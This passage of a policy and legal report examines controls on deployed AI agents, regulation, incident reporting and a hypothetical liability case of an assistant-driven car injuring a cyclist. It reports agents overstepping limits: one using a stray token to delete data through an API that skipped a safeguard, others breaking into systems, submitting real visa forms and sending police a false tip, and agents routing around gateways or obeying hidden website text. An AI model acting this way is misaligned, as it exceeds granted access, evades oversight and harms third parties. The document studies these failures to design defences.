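| Automatic checks while the agent runs | Deployer | The agent's inputs and proposed actions | A few seconds at most | The check relies on the same wrong information as the agent |
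| Tool server or gateway | Its operator | Each command and the account behind it, seldom the purpose | Under a second, unless the operator can hold the command | The agent finds another route |
| Limits in the operated system | Manufacturer | The command and the machine's sensors | Milliseconds for braking, longer for a delayed deletion | No sensor detects the danger |
| Revocation and emergency stop | User, deployer or manufacturer | A sign that something is wrong | Whatever remains before the harm | The signal arrives late, or other agents carry on |
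| Review afterwards | Deployer, insurers and regulators | Whatever the logs contain | Until the same mistake happens again | Nobody kept the records or reported the problem |

Permission is the only control that nobody has to apply in a hurry. It also needs no attention later, since an agent without a credential for the windows can't open them. But the user has to decide whether to grant access before knowing what the agent will do with it.

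A plan gives the user more information. The traveller might see "Pay for parking, then send the car to the north entrance at 17:40" and correct the time. The user has little control if the agent can change the plan after approval, but the agent will sometimes have to, for instance when the car-park barrier doesn't open. The deployer could require fresh approval for a new place, price or recipient and let the agent reorder the steps without asking.

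Once the agent is running, a separate program or AI model can check each action before it takes effect. Ordinary code can enforce a spending cap exactly. A model can judge vaguer matters, such as whether an action fits the request, but less reliably. These checks add little delay, since two seconds for each of 200 actions totals less than seven minutes.

A gateway is a server that all of an agent's commands must pass through, and a tool server can be one. When agents direct cars, the gateway's operator knows little about any single trip but can compare many. If 500 cars are sent to the same destination within a minute, something is wrong, and no single user or car could detect it. The gateway fails when the agent can bypass it. An agent that isn't allowed to pay through an API might pay through the website instead. The agent at PocketOS found a usable token in an unrelated file.

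The routes also differ in how easy they are to control. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that clicks work with almost any program, but the screen may change between the check and the click. API calls and shell commands are often easier to log, though a single call can do more damage. The paper also distinguishes where a failure becomes visible from where somebody made it possible. If an agent unlocks a car against the user's wishes, the failure becomes visible at the door, but the deployer may have made it possible weeks earlier by requesting access to every vehicle command. An extra check on unlocking the doors would not stop the agent from opening the windows.

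### When several checks are better than one

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes four layers of defence for large networks of agents: rules for the market where agents deal with each other, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Agents would get outside data through vetted gateways, and a person would verify their outputs before these affect real systems. Agents already work so fast that a deployer would have to reserve that verification for the most serious actions.

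They expect no single layer to be enough, but argue that the whole can be robust if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. That condition is hard to meet. Suppose three checks each miss 10 per cent of dangerous destinations. If their mistakes are independent, one dangerous destination in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If all three use the same outdated map, they miss the same places and one in ten gets through. Adding a camera pointed at the kerb would then help far more than a fourth check of the map.

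### Limits inside the device

The operated system is the last place to block a command. A limit there works whatever went wrong earlier, whether it was a vague request, a stolen token or hidden instructions on a website.

The Therac-25, a radiation machine that overdosed six patients, shows what can happen without hardware interlocks, which physically prevent an action while conditions are unsafe. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had them, but the Therac-25's maker relied on software instead. Investigators later learned that the Therac-20's software contained one of the same errors, which only blew fuses on that machine.

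Speed caps and expiring commands limit harm that nobody foresaw. In the DrivingBench tests, models could request up to 3.5 metres per second for 5 to 60 seconds, so an uncorrected command at top speed could carry the Corolla 17.5 to 210 metres. A ten-second limit would have cut the maximum to 35 metres, though models that were slow to respond would have spent even more time braking.

Lower speed also makes a collision less severe, because a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. At 3.5 metres per second, a car has one-sixteenth of the energy it has at 14 metres per second, which is roughly a normal city speed. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it stops in about 1.5 metres instead of 24.5.

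Some commands are dangerous only in combination. Many electric cars won't drive off while the charging cable is plugged in, and a car could similarly block commands to open its doors while it is moving. This check should run on the device, or on another system that tracks the device's current state, because two agents may each send one of the commands. For example, one agent might open the windows to cool the car just after another has locked it and told the traveller that it is secure.

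A limit does little good if the agent can remove it with the credential it already has. Railway offered a 48-hour delay on deletions, but only for deletions made through its dashboard, and the agent used the API. A carmaker that lets owners set a lower speed limit for remote trips should require them to change that limit in person or with a code that the agent never receives.

### What a device cannot know

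The usual objection to relying on device limits is that a device often cannot detect the user's purpose. A car receives the same unlock command whether the person beside it is a courier or a thief. A petrol car that receives a command to start its engine may also have no sensor to detect whether it is in the street or in a closed garage, where its exhaust could kill people in the house.

Strict limits can also cause harm. A car that could never mount a pavement would block an ambulance when that was the only way to let it pass. Customers tend to disable limits that get in their way, and a maker that adds too many may lose customers to a competitor with fewer.

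The objection is sound for actions whose safety depends on their purpose, but many actions are dangerous whatever their purpose. No errand justifies stopping in a cycle lane just past a bend, so the carmaker can prohibit it without knowing why anyone wants the car there. For other actions, the carmaker can limit the damage without judging the purpose. It could switch off a remotely started engine after ten minutes, or relock a door if nobody opens it within 30 seconds.

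The deployer could also send the purpose with the command, for example "delivery of parcel 88". The car could then refuse anything a delivery doesn't need. But a stated purpose should never make the car accept a command it would otherwise refuse, because an agent can state a false purpose. Judging the purpose therefore remains mostly the deployer's job, while the manufacturer is better placed to rule out physically dangerous actions.

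### Stopping work that other agents have already started

Suppose the traveller's assistant, agent A, has hired the delivery company's agent, B, and B has asked a courier firm's agent, C, to send somebody to the car. The traveller then disconnects A. Revoking A's token stops A, but it stops B only if B's token depends on A's and the carmaker's server receives notice of the revocation.

Revocation has no effect on C, because C sent the courier through the firm's own account and never used the traveller's permission. The courier keeps driving to a car that nobody will open. Revocation also doesn't undo a command that the car has already accepted. A credential controls only the requests made with it, so a car on its way to the station could continue unless it checks for cancellation during the trip.

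If the car's server doesn't check for cancellations, the longest delay before everything stops is the remaining life of the token plus the duration of the last command. With five-minute tokens and one-minute commands, that is six minutes. One-minute tokens reduce the delay to two minutes, but an eight-hour task then needs 480 tokens instead of 96, and a brief failure of the authorization server would interrupt legitimate work.

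Stopping the tasks themselves requires a message to each agent. Under the A2A specification, A can ask B to cancel a task, but B may be unable to comply. B would then have to ask C. If the deployer shuts A down first, there may be nobody left to send the first message. For an honest mistake, a better order is:

1. Put the machine in a safe state, for instance by stopping the car and locking it.
2. Cancel the tasks along the chain and wait for each agent to confirm.
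3. Revoke the credentials.
4. Check the machine's actual state through its own sensors.

If an attacker controls A, the deployer can't trust A to pass on a cancellation. The deployer has to revoke A's credentials immediately and contact B's operator and the carmaker directly, so it needs to know who they are.

A person endangered by a machine may have no account through which to stop it. Factory machines have red emergency-stop buttons that anyone nearby can press, and the maker of a slow delivery robot could fit one. The button works without a network connection, but strangers can misuse it. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A disabled taxi can block a road, so the button suits small, slow machines better than cars in traffic.

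### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some of these interventions, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that ranks job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness, or serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying gas.

The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also make them aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The deployer must assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system must log events automatically, and the deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

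The Act also requires a company whose tools or components go into a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This would apply to a tool-server operator, unless it made its software publicly available under a free and open-source licence. A business can also become a provider by changing a system's purpose, for example by using a general assistant to rank job applicants.

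Most of these duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

The traveller's assistant would probably not be high-risk, because fetching a private car is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. EU vehicle-approval law governs the car, which is largely outside the Act. The Commission only has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Neither law clearly requires anyone to supervise the connection between the assistant and the car. Under the AI Act, the deployer could offer this connection without an approval screen or a stop button, although product liability gives the deployer a reason to include both.

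Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including telling businesses that build on a model what it can and can't do. Developers of the most powerful models must also reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict or withdraw it, and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

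OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is the first serious test of these powers. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was still planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly starting that month, so the AI Office's earlier investigation may have been a preliminary inquiry.

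It is disputed whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Fischer and Presta think this arguably excludes the break-in, and note that the Commission's guidance, which does include cybersecurity breaches, isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A definition based on results has a drawback for agents, because the same loss of control can cause anything from no harm to a disaster.

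### Voluntary frameworks in Singapore and the United States

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which IMDA published in January 2026, is voluntary, but it isn't limited to a list of high-risk uses, so it would cover the traveller's assistant. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and access before they deploy it, make particular people accountable for it, apply technical controls throughout its life, and give users enough information to use it responsibly.

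IMDA recommends that humans approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and that organisations check over time that this approval still works. A deployer could do this by planting test requests among its reviewers' prompts. Nobody can fine a company for ignoring IMDA's framework, but a court might consider it when deciding what reasonable care requires.

American standards for agents are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a standards initiative covering agents' security, identity and ability to work together. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. The report lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work, so companies can't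 yet find those responsibilities in an American standard.

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published more specific advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. Its ten voluntary practices include monitoring agents, securing the monitors, preserving evidence, shutting down unwanted activity, and strengthening containment before restarting. They are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, but may also apply to deployers.

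Prosecutors could make companies more likely to follow voluntary standards. On 3 December the US Justice Department announced guidance for judging compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence*. Officials emphasised controls on agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing. Since prosecutors generally consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it, a deployer now has a reason to document its controls even where no law requires them.

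### The White House demand for incident reports

Review after an incident helps other companies only if they find out about it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent incidents through independent researchers, government testers and voluntary disclosures by companies, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications with the US State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to complete a practice form. When that form failed to load, the model found the real one online and submitted it. The department processed none of the applications.

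The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, responded on 9 October that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, calling this "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that the statement did not make clear how the government would enforce the demand or penalise companies that ignored it. The statement also did not set a deadline in days or define an incident.

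The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a reporting system, but the details are still to come. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan also reports that members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting. By 12 November Michael was describing progress on national reporting standards, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

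State laws set firmer deadlines but define reportable incidents narrowly. Fischer and Presta report that California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. No known escape by an AI agent has clearly met these laws' definition of a reportable incident, and GovAI notes that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, adds that these laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a company must keep.

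Deadlines also solve only part of the problem. One would have helped when OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, then waited a month before emailing a general public inbox. In July, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. A deadline that runs from discovery would hardly have shortened that delay, but better monitoring might have, because most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip.

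The federal practices define a "control incident" more usefully than the state laws do. One occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition doesn't require harm to outsiders, and a separate category covers near-misses. The PocketOS deletion would qualify, because nobody asked for it and the agent's written rules prohibited it. An agent that obeyed hidden text on a website would not, because an attacker had directed it. A car that stopped in a cycle lane because of bad coordinates probably wouldn't either, because the agent was doing what the traveller had asked.

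Incident reporting limited to frontier models leaves out many of the failures that ordinary users are likely to encounter. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that reporting should extend to openly available models and deployed agents. It cites University of Toronto research showing that openly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. When no company runs the model, the first useful report would probably come from a victim, so a reporting system has to accept reports from people outside the industry.

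Companies have a reason to report as little as they can. Hoefer warns that a candid report of what failed and when engineers knew could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system can usually avoid a penalty. A similar rule for AI could partly solve the problem by protecting the report itself, but it should not protect the underlying logs, because an injured person may have no other evidence.

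### Registries of agents

The recipient of a harmful command could use a registry to find out whom to contact. Senator Warner's bill would require providers of consumer agents to register with the FTC, and Blycha and colleagues propose linking every AI system to a legal person. The EU's planned database of high-risk systems will list systems on the market, not each running agent.

Vehicle registration is the natural model for an agent registry. It works because anyone at the scene can read the number plate, the police can stop a car without one, and the registry entry identifies a person and usually an insurer. For agents, each command would have to include a verifiable identifier, and every tool server would have to pass it on. In MCP, even the client's name is optional and unverified. Some of the systems that agents operate would also have to refuse unregistered agents, or there would be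 little reason to register.

Registering every agent would be impractical. Matias and Zhang report that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and a deployer may change an agent's model or instructions several times a month. Registering only deployers whose agents can spend money or operate machines would be more manageable, and would exempt a person whose home-built agent sorts photographs. Each entry should include a contact who can stop the agent at night. Operators of important systems should also list a contact, so that a company in OpenAI's position would not have to write to a public inbox.

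Criminals won't register, and a registered agent can still make a bad decision. A registry could also strengthen platforms that want to shut out competitors' agents, unless those platforms have to admit registered agents on fair terms, as Warner proposes for large platforms. A permanent identifier for each user's agent would also threaten privacy by letting websites follow that user across services. The identifier should therefore name the deployer and the task, and the deployer should disclose the user's identity only when the law requires it.

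## A worked case: an assistant moves a car and a cyclist is hurt

The accident in this case is hypothetical. In 2028 the traveller asks the assistant to bring the car to the station's north entrance, and another company's tool server commands the car's automated parking function. The car drives off with nobody inside and injures a cyclist near the station. The cyclist loses €250,000 in treatment costs and earnings, and a court values their pain and lasting disability at another €150,000, for a total of €400,000.

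A few assumptions simplify the case. The deployer trained the model itself and sells the assistant under its own name, so there is no separate model developer. The traveller owns the car and has insured it. All the products are new enough for the EU's 2024 Directive to apply, and the British scheme for automated vehicles is fully in force. Nobody has to watch the car while it parks.

The last assumption matters in Great Britain. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the motor insurer must compensate the victim if an automated vehicle causes an accident while "driving itself", meaning that nobody is controlling it or needs to monitor it. Some remote-parking features require the owner to watch the car and keep a finger on a button. A cyclist hit by a car in that mode couldn't claim under the Act, even if the software was faulty and the owner had no chance to react. In *Automated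 Vehicle Liability and AI*, Goudkamp finds it hard to see the sense in that result.

The 2018 Act would not have helped a cyclist in 2026 either. It covers only cars on a government list, and the government had not published one, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing*. Amendments due to take effect with the new scheme replace the list with official authorisation and require that an insured person be using the car. The traveller should meet that condition because they asked for the trip. But if hidden text on a website had made the assistant send the car, the insurer could argue that no insured person was using it.

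### Four versions of the accident

In the first version, the car reports that dirt is blocking a camera and that it may not detect people on its left. The assistant passes on the warning, and the traveller presses "Send anyway". In the second, the assistant chooses a stopping place in a cycle lane, even though the lane is marked on its map, and the cyclist runs into the car. In the third, the traveller sees a cyclist approaching a crossing that a parked van hides from the car, and types "hold". The assistant sends the message, but the tool server loses it. In the last version, every instruction is correct, but the car fails to detect a cyclist in plain view.

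| Version | What the logs would show | Who could have stopped the action |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden warning | Car: a blocked camera. Deployer: the text of the warning and the tap that dismissed it | The traveller, by cancelling; the deployer or the carmaker, by not allowing an override |
| Forbidden place | Deployer: the map and the coordinates the assistant chose. Tool server and car: the same coordinates | The deployer, by checking the map; the tool-server operator or the carmaker, by rejecting the place |
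| Lost "hold" message | Deployer: "hold" sent at 18:02:10. Car: no such message before the collision at 18:02:30 | The tool-server operator, by delivering the message; the deployer or the carmaker, by making the car stop when it loses contact |
| Undetected cyclist | Car: a lawful destination, a clear view, and no braking until impact | The carmaker |

In Great Britain, the licensed operator that oversees driverless trips might also have intervened. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence, gives automated valet parking as an example of what such an operator could oversee. The operator would have to detect and respond to problems, but it might not have access to the traveller's messages.

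Only the deployer's log would show that the traveller had dismissed a warning, because the car would not record a tap on a phone. The Department expects cars to log much the same events as UN Regulation 157 requires, including any braking, steering or acceleration by a person during automated driving. After a collision the car would also have to keep sensor data and a record of the braking and steering that its software requested. Those records would be enough to investigate the car's failure to detect the cyclist.

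The lost message is harder to trace. An investigator can tell from the car's log that "hold" never arrived, but would need the server's log of outgoing messages to tell whether the server failed to send it or the connection to the car dropped it. Under the Directive's text (Council of the EU, 2024), the presumption against defendants who withhold evidence covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". That excludes a log nobody kept, so a missing log would lead to the presumption only if the law required the product to have a logging function.

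A better design would have made the lost message harmless. At 2 metres per second, the car travelled 40 metres in the 20 seconds between the message and the collision. If the car had needed a fresh signal from the deployer every five seconds to keep moving, the deployer would have stopped sending signals after the traveller typed "hold", and the car would have begun braking within 10 metres.

### Whom the cyclist can claim against

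Laws differ between American states, so the table assumes a state where an injured person can sue for negligence or a defective product, and where their own carelessness reduces the award. Where an answer is uncertain, the table gives the fact or ruling that would decide it.

| Version | EU product liability | Great Britain | Typical US state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden warning | Carmaker and deployer. **Uncertain:** a court would have to rule on whether people may expect the car or the app to refuse the trip | Motor insurer | Traveller, for carelessness. Carmaker and deployer **uncertain:** was blocking the override a reasonable alternative design? |
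| Forbidden place | Deployer. Tool-server operator and carmaker **uncertain:** a court would have to rule on whether their products should reject illegal stopping places | Motor insurer, if the car was still moving. **Uncertain** if it had parked: a court would have to rule on whether it was still "driving itself" | Deployer, for negligence. Product claim **uncertain:** do the state's courts treat the assistant as a product? |
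| Lost "hold" message | Tool-server operator, and the deployer if it built the server into the assistant. **Uncertain:** did the server or the connection lose the message? | Motor insurer | Tool-server operator, for negligence. **Uncertain:** where was the message lost, and would reasonable care have prevented it? |
| Undetected cyclist | Carmaker | Motor insurer | Carmaker. **Uncertain:** could a reasonable alternative design have detected the cyclist? |

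The British answers are the simplest because the insurer's liability is strict. Under the 2018 Act, the cyclist has to show that the car at least partly caused the accident while driving itself, but doesn't have to identify the company at fault. Other parties remain liable, but Goudkamp points out that an injured person would have little reason to sue them.

The exception is a car that parks itself in a forbidden place. Goudkamp thinks a dangerously parked car is presumably not "driving itself", even if it parked itself, because it isn't operating at all. A cyclist who hit the car as it pulled into the lane would therefore have a claim against the insurer, but one who hit it ten minutes later might not. The later cyclist could reply that the car caused the accident when it drove into the lane. The new definition, which requires the car to be "travelling" with its automated feature engaged,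 doesn't clearly settle this. If the cyclist lost the argument, they would have to prove negligence or a defective product.

An insurer might also argue that the traveller was controlling the car, because the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines control as control of the vehicle's motion and typing "hold" was meant to stop it. A court would probably reject this argument unless the parking function relied on the traveller to watch for danger. Being able to stop a car occasionally is different from driving it, and a passenger in a driverless taxi is hardly its driver just because they can press an emergency button.

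The tool server might also count as part of the car. In the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle's "equipment" includes outside electronic equipment that interacts with equipment in the vehicle. A broad reading could include the tool server, and the company authorised to answer for the car's driving might then have to answer to regulators for the lost message. A court could instead limit the phrase to equipment that the carmaker supplied or approved. Neither reading would affect the cyclist's claim against the insurer.

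If the accident happened in Berlin, the cyclist could also claim against the traveller as the car's keeper, and the motor insurer would normally pay. German courts generally treat a car standing in traffic as "in operation", so the cyclist would be in a better position there after hitting the parked car.

If a court held the cyclist one-quarter responsible, for instance for riding at night without lights, the cyclist would receive €300,000. In Great Britain it is unclear how the court should set that fraction, because the insurer did nothing wrong that could be compared with the cyclist's mistake. The 2018 Act refers to a claim against another person without identifying that person. Goudkamp suggests imagining a human motorist who drove as the car did.

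### Dividing €400,000 when one company is insolvent

Suppose a court holds all three companies liable in the forbidden-place version. It assigns 50 per cent of the responsibility to the deployer, whose assistant chose the place, 30 per cent to the tool-server operator, whose server passed it on unchecked, and 20 per cent to the carmaker, whose car accepted it. The tool-server operator is insolvent and has no insurance that covers the claim.

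If each company pays only its own share, the cyclist receives €200,000 from the deployer and €80,000 from the carmaker. The cyclist bears the remaining €120,000.

Under joint and several liability, the cyclist can collect the full €400,000 from either solvent company. The two companies may then share the operator's part in proportion to their own. Together they hold 70 of the 100 percentage points, so the deployer bears 50/70 of the loss and the carmaker 20/70. If the law doesn't spread the missing share, the result depends on whom the cyclist sues:

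| Rule | Deployer bears | Carmaker bears | Cyclist receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company pays only its share | €200,000 | €80,000 | €280,000 |
| Joint and several, with the missing share spread in proportion | about €285,700 | about €114,300 | €400,000 |
| Joint and several without spreading, and the deployer pays first | €320,000 | €80,000 | €400,000 |
| Joint and several without spreading, and the carmaker pays first | €200,000 | €200,000 | €400,000 |

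Spreading the loss is fairer to the carmaker than leaving it with whichever company the cyclist sued. The carmaker could still object to paying €34,300 more than its share because of a company it may not have chosen. If the deployer selected the operator and could have checked its finances and insurance, there is a good argument for making the deployer bear the whole €120,000. The argument is weaker if the carmaker had approved the operator's access to its cars.

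The Directive leaves this division to national law, and under Germany's Civil Code the remaining debtors split any share that can't be collected from one of them. If the operator is a small software company, the deployer might have waived its right to recover money from the operator. The carmaker could then reasonably refuse to share a loss that the deployer had agreed to bear.

If every liable company were insolvent, joint liability would not help the cyclist. The Council of the EU's text allows member states to pay victims from a compensation scheme in that case, preferably one funded without public money, but does not require them to have one.

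American states differ widely on when a defendant must pay more than its own share. Under the Florida rule that limited Tesla's payment in the Benavides case, the cyclist would receive €280,000. In Texas, a defendant usually becomes liable for the whole sum only if its share is greater than 50 per cent. The deployer's share is exactly 50 per cent, so one more percentage point could get the cyclist the remaining €120,000. The deployer would meet Iowa's threshold, which is 50 per cent or more, but that rule covers only economic losses such as treatment costs and lost earnings.

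California's general rule makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses but not for pain and suffering. The cyclist would receive the full €250,000 for treatment and lost earnings, plus 70 per cent of the €150,000 for pain and suffering (€105,000), for a total of €355,000. Some product claims are exceptions.

### How the motor insurer recovers its money

In Great Britain the insurer pays the cyclist without waiting for the companies to settle their dispute, so the cyclist does not bear the operator's insolvency. The insurer can then claim under the 2018 Act:

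1. A judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement fixes what the insurer owes the cyclist.
2. The insurer looks for anyone else who is liable to the cyclist for the accident. That person is under the same liability to the insurer.
3. The insurer has two years from the date in step 1 to sue.
4. If the insurer recovers more than it agreed or was ordered to pay the cyclist, it gives the cyclist the difference. For example, an insurer that settled for €350,000 and recovered €400,000 would owe the cyclist €50,000, leaving interest aside.

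The Act lets the insurer enforce the liability that the other party had to the cyclist. The insurer cannot bring an ordinary contribution claim, in which a court decides how much each party should fairly pay, against someone it can sue under this procedure. Under English law, a company that helped cause a single injury is usually liable for all of it. The insurer could therefore claim €400,000 from the deployer, which would itself have to seek a contribution from the carmaker. On this reading, which no court has tested, the operator's insolvency would cost the two companies money but not the insurer.

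The insurer still has to prove that the deployer or the carmaker was liable, which the cyclist doesn't have to do under the Act. The insurer should have a good claim against the carmaker if the car missed a cyclist in plain view. A product claim against the deployer is less certain, because Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not clearly cover software supplied on its own. Unless a ruling or reform settles this, the insurer might have to prove that the deployer was negligent. Goudkamp notes that product claims in the UK are expensive and seldom succeed. If the insurer can't recover the money, people who pay for motor insurance bear the cost.

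The insurer would have trouble recovering the cost from the traveller who dismissed the camera warning. The 2018 Act lets a policy provide for recovery from an insured person in two situations: the person made or knew about prohibited software alterations, or failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. Dismissing a warning fits neither situation. The insurer might try to sue the traveller for negligence under the general recovery rule, but the same policy normally covers the traveller's liability to others, so the insurer would be claiming money that it had agreed to pay.

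Connecting the assistant could be a bigger risk for the traveller. Suppose the policy prohibits connections to outside software, and the traveller had to install a digital key in the car to use the tool server. If installing the key counts as altering the car's software and directly caused the accident, the traveller could have to repay the insurer under the policy. If the key only lets the car recognise a new sender, a court might not consider it an alteration.

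Evidence could disappear before the insurer sues. The Department for Transport is considering a requirement to keep certain vehicle data for 39 months, the three years a cyclist normally has to sue plus three months to retrieve the data. By late July 2026 the government had not published its response to the call for evidence, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). If the cyclist sued after 35 months and settled a year later, the insurer's two years would end almost six years after the accident. A sensible insurer would copy the car's data as soon as it received the claim. It would also need to ask the deployer and the tool-server operator for their logs, because the proposed requirement concerns vehicle data.

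Under the Council of the EU's text, an insurer that has legally taken over the cyclist's rights can bring the product claim itself. National law determines when it takes over those rights and how much it can recover. A German insurer might have to collect about €285,700 from the deployer and €114,300 from the carmaker separately, instead of claiming the full amount from one of them. It would recover less if the court also assigned the traveller a share for the ordinary risk of running a car. The size of that reduction would depend on how the court weighed that risk against the product defect.

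An American motor insurer normally pays only if the person it insures is liable. The traveller is likely to be liable if they dismissed the camera warning, but this is doubtful if the car simply failed to detect the cyclist. Goudkamp mentions that some states have passed laws making manufacturers liable for damage caused by autonomous vehicles, so the cyclist might have to claim against the carmaker first. The traveller's policy might also be far too small, since many states require as little as $25,000 of cover for each injured person.

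An American insurer that paid the full €400,000 could try to recover the other parties' shares through a contribution claim. After a settlement, many states allow this only if the settlement also released those parties from the cyclist's claims. An insurer that settled only the traveller's liability could therefore lose its right to contribution, even if the logs clearly showed that another company was at fault.
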